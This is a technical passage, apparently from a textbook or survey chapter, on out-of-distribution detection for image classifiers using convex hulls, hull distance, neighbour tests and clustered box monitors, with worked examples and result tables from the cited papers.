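A linear program answers the question without the faces. A linear program is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, and solvers for it are fast and standard. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, use one to decide whether a point $z$ lies in the hull. The solver looks for weights that satisfy

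$$\sum_i\alpha_i x_i=z,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0.$$

The point $z$ is inside the hull exactly when such weights exist. The solver's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it has to start again for every new image. With 50,000 references and 64 features, it must search for 50,000 weights that satisfy 65 equations each time.

The hull distance is the distance from $z$ to the closest point of the hull:

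$$d_H(z)=\min_{\alpha}\Big\lVert z-\sum_i\alpha_i x_i\Big\rVert\quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_i\ge0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

Minimising the square of this length is a quadratic program, meaning the constraints are still linear but the quantity to minimise contains squares. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not also a global one.

The new point (3, 3) lies outside the hull of our three references. To reach it, we would need a weight of 3/4 on (4, 0) and 3/4 on (0, 4). These add up to 1.5, so the weight on (0, 0) would have to be −0.5, which the constraints forbid. The closest point of the hull is (2, 2), halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4), at a distance of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}=1.41$. We can verify this without a solver. Every reference has coordinates that add up to at most 4, so the same holds for every weighted average, and (2, 2) is the closest point to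 (3, 3) that meets this condition. The nearest reference is 3.16 away. Hull distance can never exceed the distance to the nearest reference, because each reference is a point of the hull.

The quadratic program takes a lot of computation for real image collections. Yousefzadeh solved it for CIFAR-10 in pixel space, where the table of references has 50,000 rows and 3,072 columns and takes up about 600 megabytes at four bytes per number. His solver improves the weights step by step, and each step reads the whole table twice, so it takes about as long as two exact nearest-neighbour searches. He shortened the search without changing the answer by solving the problem for part of the training set first, then adding the rest in parts and continuing from the previous solution each time. An approximate algorithm was faster still and generally estimated the distances well.

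The solution usually gives weight to only a few training images. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the closest point in the hull was a weighted average of 26 of the 50,000 training images.

### Points in a hole

Now place eight references evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their average, with a weight of 1/8 each, is the centre of the circle, so the centre has a hull distance of 0. Yet it lies 1 unit from every reference, while neighbouring references are only 0.77 apart. Compare it with a new point on the circle itself, halfway between two references:

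| New point | Hull distance | Distance to nearest reference |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the circle | 0 | 1.00 |
| On the circle, between two references | 0.08 | 0.39 |

If ID images lie on the circle, the centre is the unusual point. A nearest-neighbour alarm with a threshold of 0.5 flags the centre and accepts the point on the circle. A hull alarm can't do this at any threshold, because it ranks the centre as less unusual than the point on the circle. Adding more references on the circle doesn't help, since the centre stays inside the hull. Replacing the single hull with several small ones around local neighbourhoods would leave the centre outside all of them.

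The convex hull of an image collection also contains regions with no realistic images. In pixel space, the hull of the CIFAR-10 training set includes the average of all its images, which is a blur that shows no object, and an equal blend of a frog image and a truck image. Like any weighted average of training images, both have a hull distance of zero.

### Why new images fall outside the hull

A convex hull test can wrongly accept images that fall in a hole in the training data. In many dimensions, it is much more common for the test to wrongly reject in-distribution images because they fall outside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the training set.

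Under one definition, a model interpolates when a new sample lies in the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates when the sample lies outside it. The definition depends only on the sample's position, not on how well the model performs there.

The next premise is a theorem about random points. Spread $N$ points evenly and independently through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that one more such point falls in their hull goes to zero unless $N$ grows exponentially. Balestriero and colleagues put the dividing line at

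$$N=\frac{2^{d/2}}{d},$$

which comes to about 11 trillion points for $d=100$. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images.

They credit this condition to Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, whose theorem concerns a different event. Bárány and Füredi asked when all the points are corners of their common hull, so that none lies inside the hull of the others. This stops being likely at roughly $2^{d/2}$ points, give or take a power of $d$. With so many points, a few will probably fall inside the hull of the rest even if each has only a minute chance of doing so. One particular new point needs far more company before it has a fair chance. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, prove that in high dimensions its chance of falling inside approaches $e^{-x}$ when the number of points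 is

$$n=\left(\frac{d}{2x}\right)^{d/2}.$$

An even chance corresponds to $x=0.69$. For $d=100$, the formula then gives about $10^{93}$ points, so the correct condition makes the case for points in a ball much stronger. But the number depends heavily on how the data are spread. Bonnet and colleagues cite an earlier result that the hull of random corners of a cube fills nearly the whole cube once there are more than about $1.213^d$ of them. For $d=100$, that is only 240 million. We can't infer from either figure how many photographs would be enough.

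The third premise is about which dimension to put into such formulas. Balestriero and colleagues argue that it should be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. Photographs may vary in only a few basic ways despite their thousands of pixels, and so lie on a curved surface of low dimension, but they argue that the surface's own dimension makes no difference. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but the smallest flat space containing it is a plane, and a new point on the circle falls outside the polygon formed by the references. In simulations with 500,000 trials, they placed data on a single curve that bends through more and more dimensions. The number of points needed to keep the same chance of a new point falling inside the convex hull grew exponentially, even though one number is enough to describe a position on the curve. When they instead confined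 the data to a flat four-dimensional space, adding further dimensions around it did not change the number of points needed.

The evidence for the last premise, that real image collections spread over many flat dimensions, is experimental. Balestriero and colleagues first worked with pixels, using MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet. They kept only a small patch from the centre of each image, or shrank the whole image, and counted how many test images lay in the training hull. The share fell exponentially as they kept more pixel values, and became negligible well before the images reached full size.

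They then tested feature vectors from a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer network) pretrained on ImageNet. They randomly selected 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features. The table gives the share of test images inside the training hull.

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Any point inside the hull in all 512 features is also inside it when only 30 of them are used, because the same weighted average of training points still gives that point. The shares in the last column are therefore upper limits for the full feature vector. A network with random weights gave similar results for CIFAR and ImageNet.

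New points can also fall outside the hull because there are too few training images. Barbiero and colleagues point out that when there are more dimensions than samples, the hull is flat and has no volume, so a new point will almost surely fall outside it. For example, three points in ordinary space form a flat triangle, and a fourth point placed at random will not land exactly in its plane. An ImageNet class has about 1,200 training images, and many networks represent each image with 2,048 features, so the hull of a single class in such a network is flat.

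### What this means for an alarm

A detector that flags every image outside the hull would catch nearly every OOD image, but it would also flag nearly every in-distribution one. Yousefzadeh found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the training hull in pixel space. The same was true of the 64-number feature vectors for CIFAR-10. The false alarm rate on these test sets would therefore be 100%, and the detector has no threshold that could be adjusted to lower it.

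The rule can fail even in two dimensions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) considers the most favourable case, in which ID data fill a convex region and OOD data never enter it. The hull of the ID samples then stays inside the region, so the rule misses no OOD point. For data on a line, the hull also comes to cover nearly all ID data as the samples accumulate. In two or more dimensions, however, the hull of any finite sample covers almost none of the ID data for some distributions. One example is a disc with 99% of the probability spread evenly around its rim. A polygon inside the disc can touch the rim only at its corners, so it covers at most 1% of the ID data, however many corners it has.

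Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the mathematics of Balestriero and colleagues but questions their choice of space. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, on the 128 features of several small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Compressing the features to eight numbers, or in some cases four, left classification accuracy almost unchanged. In these compressed spaces, nearly all test images fell inside the training hull, compared with about half when he used 16 numbers.

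The two findings are compatible, because the autoencoder can straighten out a curve. Points along an arc lie outside the hull of its two ends, but if we measure position along the arc, they fall between the ends. This could make hull membership a usable test again, since it would no longer flag ordinary images as OOD. However, Bonnasse-Gahot tested no OOD images, and the autoencoder learned only from ID features, so it may well place OOD images inside the hull too.

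In his 16-number space, he also used hull membership and distance to the nearest training image to predict whether the classifier would label a test image correctly. Distance contributed most of the predictive power, and the effect of membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were misclassified more often, while images just outside the hull but close to a training image tended to be classified correctly. The comparison concerns errors on ID images, so it is only indirect evidence that distance is better than membership for OOD detection.

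### How far outside the images lie

Even if every image lies outside the hull, the distance to the hull may separate ordinary images from strange ones. Yousefzadeh measured this distance for all the CIFAR-10 test images. In pixel space, it averaged 10% of the hull's diameter (the largest distance between any two training images) and ranged from 1% to 27%. He concludes that a classifier has to extrapolate, but only moderately.

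Comparing these distances with the diameter makes them look smaller than they are, because two extreme photographs set the diameter. It is 13,621 units, close to the 14,134 units between a pure black and a pure white image, the longest distance possible at this image size. The average test image lies about 1,360 units from the hull, which is 28% of the average distance between two training images (4,838 units). As a control, Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values and found much larger hull distances. So the training images stretch the hull towards new photographs, and hull distance contains some information about what an ordinary photograph looks like.

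The gap between an image and the hull also affects classification. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each test image with the closest point of the pixel-space hull, the network's accuracy dropped from above 90% to 33%. Most of the replacements were so unclear that a person would struggle to name the object.

In the 64-dimensional feature space, moving test images to the hull did not change accuracy. Yousefzadeh also compared each test image's distance to the hull with its distance to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the network's predicted class changes. The hull was closer for 78.3% of test images. For the first image in the test set, a cat, the hull was 0.51 away and the nearest boundary was 2.55 away.

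The remaining 21.7% includes a photograph of a bird between parallel wires, which lay 2.14 from the hull and only 0.37 from a decision boundary. When Yousefzadeh erased the wires, the hull distance fell to 0.61 and the distance to the boundary rose to 1.23. No bird in the training set had such wires around it. The example shows that hull distance in feature space responds to unfamiliar surroundings as well as to unfamiliar objects, so an alarm based on this distance might flag a photograph of a familiar object.

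#### The evidence from MNIST and CIFAR-10

Yousefzadeh and Mollick propose hull distance as a straightforward measure for OOD detection. They measured how far the test images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) lie from the hull of the MNIST training set in pixel space. They report that this distance separates most images of the two collections, but they do not give a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

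This pair is among the easiest for OOD detection, so the MNIST result shows only that hull distance can work on an easy problem. MNIST images show pale strokes on a black background, so most of their pixels are close to zero, while photographs fill the frame. Counting the dark pixels would probably also separate the two collections. The test used pixel space, where brightness dominates distances, rather than the feature space where the hull looked more meaningful, and it measured distances only from the MNIST hull. A harder and more useful test would measure whether distance to a CIFAR-10 hull in feature space separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and whether it does so better than distance to the nearest neighbours.

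There is better evidence that the hulls of individual classes carry information. Yousefzadeh cites an earlier experiment that reduced each MNIST image to 100 numbers and measured its distance to the hull of every digit class. These distances were enough to predict the right digit for more than 98.5% of the test images, which were again all ID.

### p-DkNN: neighbour tests with a hull limit

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) uses class hulls as the last step of a longer procedure. The procedure extends Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, Papernot and McDaniel's method of counting neighbours' labels at every layer, by replacing the counts with statistical tests on distances. The "p" stands for p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

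1. Run the new image through the network. At every layer, measure its Euclidean distance to each image in a validation set, which contains labelled ID images that the network did not train on. Keep the $k$ closest and their labels.
2. At each layer, test whether the average distance differs between the classes among these neighbours. The test is an analysis of variance, which compares several averages at once.
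3. If they differ, compare the classes in pairs with t-tests. A small p-value for "dog against cat" means that the image is closer to the dogs. Each comparison also yields an effect size, the difference between the two average distances divided by the spread of the distances to the closer class. If the cats are 5 units away on average and the dogs 3, with a spread of 0.5, the effect size is (5 − 3)/0.5 = 4.
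4. Correct the p-values for the large number of tests, since some would look significant by luck. Then combine them, first across layers and then across competing classes. Each time, take the average and double it.
5. If the smallest combined p-value is below a chosen level, predict the class with the largest effect size. Otherwise, abstain.
6. Compute the distance from the image to the convex hull of the predicted class. If it exceeds a limit $\gamma$, calibrated beforehand, reject the image.

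Doubling the average keeps the combined p-value valid however strongly the layers depend on one another, but it also makes the method conservative. Suppose "dog against cat" has p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 at three layers. Their average is 0.02, which doubles to 0.04. If the combined p-value for "dog against horse" is 0.03, the average over the two rivals is 0.035, which doubles to a final p-value of 0.07. At the 5% level, the method abstains, even though each comparison was significant on its own.

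These tests, like label counts, can miss images that are far from all the training data, so the hull limit is used to reject them. If an image is 100 units from the dogs and 110 from the cats, the t-test may strongly favour "dog", and only a limit on the distance itself can reject the image.

#### Results on points in a plane

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the full procedure on artificial data with two features. The comparison includes ReBeL and Trust Score, two other detectors that use neighbours. Three classes form round clusters centred on (3, 3), (13, 3) and (5, 7). One OOD set lies at (23, 3), well beyond the second cluster, and another lies at (8, 3), between the first two clusters. A third set straddles the border between two classes, and a detector should accept about half of its points. All the methods accept 96.5% of ID points.

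| Method | Accepted beyond the clusters | Accepted in the gap | Accepted on the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 100% | 91.5% | 49.6% |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 100% | 99.9% | 75.1% |
| ReBeL | 97.5% | 87.1% | 66.7% |
| Trust Score | 4.0% | 0.5% | 53.3% |
| p-DkNN | 0% | 0% | 49.8% |

The hull limit accounted for every rejection beyond the clusters and for 47% of those in the gap. Inconclusive p-values accounted for the other 53%, and for all the rejections on the border. In this setting, the hull limit rejected points that the tests between classes could not. But Trust Score rejected nearly all the same points without a hull, so the result does not show that a hull is necessary.

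#### Results on images

The full set of precautions rejected too many ID images. On MNIST, a strict version could reject 10% of them, although the classifier was right about 99% of the time. For this reason, Dziedzic and colleagues left out the hull limit in their image experiments, took the neighbours from the training set, and gave later layers more weight. The next table therefore covers only the neighbour tests. The methods accept about 96% of ID images on MNIST, 91% on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 89% to 90% on SVHN and GTSRB (German traffic signs). NotMNIST contains printed letters.

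| ID images | OOD images | Accepted, softmax confidence | Accepted, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | Accepted, p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 20.0% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 6.8% | 30.0% | 17.0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 77.4% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 74.8% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 54.5% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
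| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 21.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |

p-DkNN has the lowest figure in three of the eight rows. It improves on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors in six, but often by little, and softmax confidence does better on traffic signs. Against deliberately crafted inputs, p-DkNN generally accepted fewer than the other two methods did, though many still got through.

The hull limit has not been tested on images. Nearly every ID image would have a positive hull distance, so the rule would depend entirely on the choice of $\gamma$. The early layers of these networks also produce far more numbers than a class has validation images, so the class hulls are flat in those layers. Neither problem arose in the two-dimensional experiment.

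### Stray training points and trimming by volume

A single unusual training image can greatly enlarge the hull. Adding a fourth reference at (20, 20) to the three at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) increases the hull's area from 8 to 80. The point (3, 3), which was 1.41 units outside, is now inside. So is (10, 10), although its nearest reference is 11.7 units away. A stray reference affects a nearest-neighbour detector only for new points close to it, but it extends the hull across the whole region between itself and the other references, because every weighted average of the references counts as inside.

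Image classifiers do produce such strays, which is why Liu and colleagues clip extreme feature values.

Itai and colleagues instead remove points from the hull according to how much volume they add. For each corner of the hull, their algorithm computes the volume that would remain without it. It then deletes the corner whose removal leaves the smallest volume, and repeats the process.

| Reference removed | Area of the remaining hull |
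|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 72 |
| (4, 0) | 40 |
| (0, 4) | 40 |
| (20, 20) | 8 |

The algorithm deletes (20, 20) first. The hard part is knowing when to stop, since removing any corner shrinks the hull. Itai and colleagues express the aim as maximising

$$|S|-\lambda\,\mathrm{vol}(H(S)),$$

where $S$ is the set of points kept and $\lambda$ sets how many points a given reduction in volume is worth. In practice, they stop when the latest reduction is less than 1% of the first, or at the bend in the curve of volume against points removed.

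In the worst case, the number of operations grows with the fourth power of the number of points, $n$. There can be up to $n$ rounds with up to $n$ corners each, and every corner requires a new hull, which takes about $n^2$ operations. For 50,000 points, this is about $6\times10^{18}$ operations, and the $n^2$ estimate holds only in low dimensions. Itai and colleagues therefore reduced their data to two dimensions before computing any hull.

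The algorithm was tested on ten tabular datasets, including measurements of glass, radar signals, breast cancer records and network traffic. They had 148 to 60,632 rows and 7 to 41 columns. None contained photographs or feature vectors from an image classifier. The algorithm also searched a fixed dataset for anomalies already in it, rather than screening new images.

The results are average F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of flagged points that are true anomalies with the share of anomalies that the method flags. The trimming method stops at the bend in the volume curve and uses t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions in a way meant to keep neighbours together. Isolation Forest finds points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and Local Outlier Factor compares the density around a point with that around its neighbours. The second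 column covers four collections whose hulls shrank a lot in the first ten steps, which one can check without knowing which points are anomalies.

| Method | F1, all ten collections | F1, four suitable collections |
|---|---|---|
| Volume trimming | 0.234 | 0.166 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.262 | 0.090 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.211 | 0.110 |

Trimming is competitive here, but all the scores are low. Across the ten collections, about 23% of the points it flagged were anomalies, and it found about 22% of all the anomalies.

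Reducing the data to two dimensions also changes which points lie inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues demonstrated this with the corners of a many-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others. When they plotted the corners in two dimensions with eight common techniques, including t-SNE, many corners appeared to lie inside the hull. A hull trimmed in such a plot may therefore correspond poorly to the hull in the original features. Standard t-SNE also cannot place a new point in an existing plot, so a detector could not use it directly to score incoming images.

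Itai and colleagues also constructed a case in which trimming fails. The ordinary points form a ring, and the anomalies sit in the middle. Isolation Forest found them all, with an F1 score of 1, while volume trimming scored 0 even when given the number of points to remove. As with the eight references on a circle, the anomalies add nothing to the hull's volume, so the algorithm deletes ordinary points from the outer edge of the ring instead.

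## Boxes, cones and other bounding shapes

Testing a new image against the convex hull of the references takes a lot of computation, and the hull encloses holes where no reference lies. Testing against a box takes much less computation. A box sets a lowest and a highest permitted value for each feature, which the designer reads off the reference images. With $m$ features, a box needs $2m$ stored numbers and at most $2m$ comparisons per new image, regardless of the number of references.

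A single box encloses even more empty space than the hull. It is convex and contains every reference, so it contains their hull. For the references (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the hull has an area of 8 and the box has an area of 16. Dividing the references into groups and drawing a small box around each group can reduce the empty space.

The eight references are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, starting at (1, 0). Each reference is paired with the next one around the circle, and a box encloses each pair.

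| Shape | Enclosed area | Contains the empty centre | Share of new points on the circle inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 2.83 | Yes | 0% |
| One box | 4.00 | Yes | 100% |
| Four boxes | 0.83 | No | 50% |

The four boxes exclude the hole, but they also exclude the arcs between neighboring pairs. If ID images are spread evenly around the circle, the detector wrongly flags half of the new ones as OOD.

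Grouping also limits the damage from stray images. Adding a reference at (20, 20) to the three above enlarges their single box from an area of 16 to 400. If the stray instead has its own box, that box has no width and accepts only an exact copy.

Even a small box fits some groups badly. A ball fills 79% of the smallest box around it in two dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) also point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that separate ranges ignore how features vary together. If two features always rise together, from (1, 1) to (5, 5), the point (1, 5) is within both ranges although no reference resembles it. An ellipsoid based on the Mahalanobis distance would exclude it.

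### The box monitor

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, turned these ideas into a detector:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the output of a chosen layer near the end. Keep only the images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Separate the recorded vectors by class.
3. Split each class into clusters with k-means, which assigns every vector to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. Start with one cluster and add more, until another one would reduce the total squared distance to the centres by less than a chosen share $\tau$.
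4. For every cluster, record the lowest and highest value of each feature.
5. Give a new image to the network and note the predicted class. Sound the alarm if the image's vector lies outside every box of that class.

In their worked example, a small network has two features in the watched layer. For one class, the five training vectors are (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so its box runs from 0 to 0.04 in the first feature and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. The other class's box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 and from 0.45 to 0.51. A new image with the vector (0.02, 0.35) passes if the network predicts the first class. If the network predicts the second class, the method flags the image, even though its vector lies in the first class's box.

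A monitor can also watch several layers. Each layer then has its own boxes, and an image passes only if every layer accepts it.

#### Experiments with withheld classes

Henzinger and colleagues ran tests on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs. In each dataset, they trained networks on some of the classes and used images from the remaining classes as the unknowns. This is usually a harder test than taking the unknown images from a different dataset.

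The baseline rules rejected images whose softmax confidence fell below 0.9 or 0.99. They performed poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes, even after an adjustment for the number of classes. On MNIST, monitoring more layers produced more alarms, and most of the extra ones were correct. Combining layers worked better than any single layer when the network was trained on few digits, but the last hidden layer was precise enough on its own when the network was trained on many.

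False alarms depended on how much training data each class had. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to cover each class fully, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters ($\tau=0.3$ instead of 0.07) and enlarged every box by 10%. On MNIST with five known digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed every false alarm.

In another variant, they expanded the boxes to include the test images of the known classes as well. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because a box contains every image used to build it. But detection of the unknown classes often hardly changed, so the boxes could grow enough to hold the missing ID images without taking in many unknown ones.

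They also tried other shapes on MNIST. Balls were too coarse, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while features vary by different amounts. "Octagons" add limits on pairs of features, so they can exclude a point like (1, 5) in the example above. But the number of limits grows with the square of the number of features, and checking the test images took 121 seconds instead of 2. Boxes in four layers detected more unknown digits than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms. Because the boxes had three extra layers, this result is better evidence about computing time than about which shape fits better.

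### How coarse the boxes should be

The clustering setting $\tau$ controls how tightly the boxes fit. At $\tau=1$, each class gets one large box. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the clusters shrink until some contain a single image. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) proposes a way to measure how coarse the boxes are without using OOD images.

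One global box encloses all $n$ vectors of a class. Dividing each feature's range into $n$ equal intervals cuts this box into a grid of cells. The grid excludes features that never vary. The "clustering coverage" is the share of cells that the small boxes touch.

The paper's example has five vectors in two clusters. One cluster holds (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), and the other holds (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). With five vectors, the global box is divided into 5 × 5 = 25 cells. The box around the first cluster touches four cells, and the box around the second touches three. Coverage is 7/25, or 0.28, so clustering has removed at least 72% of the global box. The measure is rough because it includes every cell that a box touches, while by area the two small boxes fill only 12.5% of the global one.

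With hundreds of features, there are too many cells to list, but the number of cells a box touches is the product of the number of intervals it touches in each feature. Wu and colleagues add up these products to get an upper limit on the coverage, then subtract the overlaps between pairs of boxes to get a lower limit. On MNIST, the two limits were almost identical.

Coverage barely changed when $\tau$ was close to 0 or 1. Most of the change came in an intermediate range, which a binary search can find. A designer then needs to try values only within that range.

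#### A third verdict

Wu and colleagues also build a second set of boxes for each class, from images that the network wrongly assigned to it. The monitor accepts a new image if it lies only in boxes of correctly classified images, returns "uncertain" if it lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects it otherwise. If many verdicts are uncertain, either the boxes are too coarse or the network itself does not separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones well. Shrinking the boxes helps only with the first problem and can hide the second, because boxes around single images rarely overlap.

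They built 480 monitors for an MNIST network, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of $\tau$, and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 FashionMNIST images. On the output layer, the monitors raised few false alarms but missed many FashionMNIST images. Smaller boxes caught many more of these images, and in most cases the number of accepted digits fell only once $\tau$ dropped below 0.1, so most settings were too coarse. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, however, $\tau$ made no difference.

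Choosing a separate $\tau$ for each class gave better results than using one value for all. However, if the best value for each class is picked on the test images, the results will always be at least as good as with a shared value, because the shared value is one of the options. A fair test would choose the settings on tuning outliers and measure the gain on other OOD images. The best layer was the output layer for MNIST and usually the fourth from the end for FashionMNIST, and Wu and colleagues found no rule for predicting it.

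#### Empty corners

Even tight boxes have corners that no training image occupies. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*. A box runs from 0 to 1 in one feature and from 2 to 3 in the other, and it holds the training vectors (0.1, 2.9), (0.3, 2.6), (0.6, 2.3), (0.8, 2.8) and (0.9, 2.1). The monitor accepts a new vector at (0, 2), although the nearest training vector is 0.67 away.

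A box with $m$ features has $2^m$ corners. With 64 features, it has about $1.8\times10^{19}$, and 50,000 training images can occupy at most 50,000 of them. Cheng, Wu and colleagues searched for the empty corners farthest from the training data and fed the corresponding feature values directly into the rest of the network. The network made overconfident predictions there, so they retrained its later layers to give low confidence at such points. They avoided generating images for these corners because natural-looking ones are hard to make, so this work does not measure how often real OOD images land in an empty corner.

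### Why strict boxes raise false alarms

Henzinger and colleagues prove that once new ID images no longer enlarge the boxes, every alarm is genuine. The difficulty is in reaching that point. Suppose that a box contains $n$ reference images and a new ID image comes from the same source. Consider one feature, and assume that its values are continuous, so that ties don't occur. Each of the $n+1$ images is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new image exceeds the recorded maximum with probability $1/(n+1)$. It falls below the recorded minimum with the same probability. The chance that it leaves the range is therefore

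$$\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

This holds for any continuous distribution. With 50 references, the chance is 2/51, or 3.9%. That is small for one feature, but a network with 512 features gives the new image 512 chances to leave the box. On average it leaves

$$512\times\frac{2}{51}\approx 20$$

ranges. Averages add up whether or not the features are related, so this number requires no assumption of independence.

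| References in the box | Example | Expected violations, 512 features |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | One box for a CIFAR-10 class | 0.2 |
| 500 | One box for a CIFAR-100 class | 2.0 |
| 71 | A CIFAR-10 class in 70 clusters | 14 |
| 50 | | 20 |
| 23 | A CIFAR-100 class in 22 clusters | 43 |

The false alarm rate depends on how the features are related. If they were all independent, a box built from 50 reference images would contain only about one in 800 million new ID images. If they all rose and fell together, it would contain 96% of them. Real features lie somewhere in between. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% for any relationship between the features would require about 20,500 references per box, roughly four times the number of training images per class in CIFAR-10.

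The calculation is simplified. A new image only has to fit inside one of several boxes, which lowers the number of violations. Zeros also lower it, because many features after a ReLU unit are exactly zero and a repeated zero stays within the range. But a network fits its training images more closely than new ones, so ranges recorded on training images may be too narrow, which would raise the number of violations. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in *Outside the Box* had 99% accuracy on its training images but only 71% on new ones.

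The number of violations is more informative than whether there are any. If the features were independent, the violation count for ID images tested against the 50-image box would have a standard deviation of 4.4, so about 95% of these images would have 27 violations or fewer. An image with 10% of its features out of range would have 51 violations and clearly stand out. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes an early rule of this kind by Hashemi and colleagues. The rule sets each range to a fixed number of standard deviations on either side of the feature's mean, and flags an image only if more than a chosen number of its features are out of range.

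### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) combines clustered boxes with a count of violations. The method also monitors convolutional layers, which come earlier in the network than the usual feature vector.

#### The monitored variables

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and each filter, or channel, produces a grid of responses. Recording a range for every position would require a huge number of variables and might trigger a false alarm when an object moves. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore summarise each channel with three numbers, taken before the ReLU step: the share of positions with a positive response, the lowest response and the highest response. These numbers don't depend on where in the grid the responses occur.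 For a grid with the four responses 3, −1, 0.5 and −2, they are 0.5, −2 and 3.

A layer with 512 channels gives 1,536 variables. The method adds the ordinary feature vector from the last layer before the output. It scales each layer's list of minima, each layer's list of maxima and the feature vector to unit length. The shares already lie between 0 and 1.

#### The clusters

Clustering images by many variables is hard for the same reasons that distances are less informative in many dimensions. Yahiaoui and colleagues form the clusters using only the shares of positive responses, then record the range of every variable. They measure the difference between two images as the sum of the absolute differences between their shares.

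The clustering starts with every image of a class in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It uses complete linkage, which defines the distance between two clusters as the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. This discourages long, thin clusters, which would need large boxes. A class with $n$ training images gets $\sqrt n$ clusters, rounded down, so a CIFAR-10 class gets 70 and a CIFAR-100 class gets 22.

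Clustering images by which units they activate can make the accepted region less fragmented. In a ReLU network, the images that fit one box can form up to $2^b$ separate convex pieces in pixel space, where $b$ is the number of monitored values whose range includes both negative and positive numbers. If the images in a cluster activate nearly the same units, fewer ranges cross zero, so $b$ is smaller. The result holds exactly for fully connected networks without the scaling to unit length, because that scaling bends the flat sides of the pieces.

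#### The score

Let $\varphi_i(x)$ be the $i$-th monitored variable of a new image, and let $L_{c,i}$ and $U_{c,i}$ be its lowest and highest values in cluster $c$. For a class with the set of clusters $C_k$, the violation count is

$$\text{count}(x,k)=\min_{c\in C_k}\;\#\{\,i:\varphi_i(x)<L_{c,i}\ \text{or}\ \varphi_i(x)>U_{c,i}\,\}.$$

The violation distance adds up how far the variables lie outside their ranges:

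$$\text{distance}(x,k)=\min_{c\in C_k}\sum_i\max\{L_{c,i}-\varphi_i(x),\;0,\;\varphi_i(x)-U_{c,i}\}.$$

Suppose that a class has two boxes and three monitored variables, and a new image has the values 0.62, 0.43 and 0.10.

| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Violations | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.30 | 2 | 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 |
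| Box 2 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |

The count is 1, from box 2, and the distance is 0.05, from box 1. A tiny excess adds as much to the count as a huge one, while a few variables with large excesses can dominate the distance.

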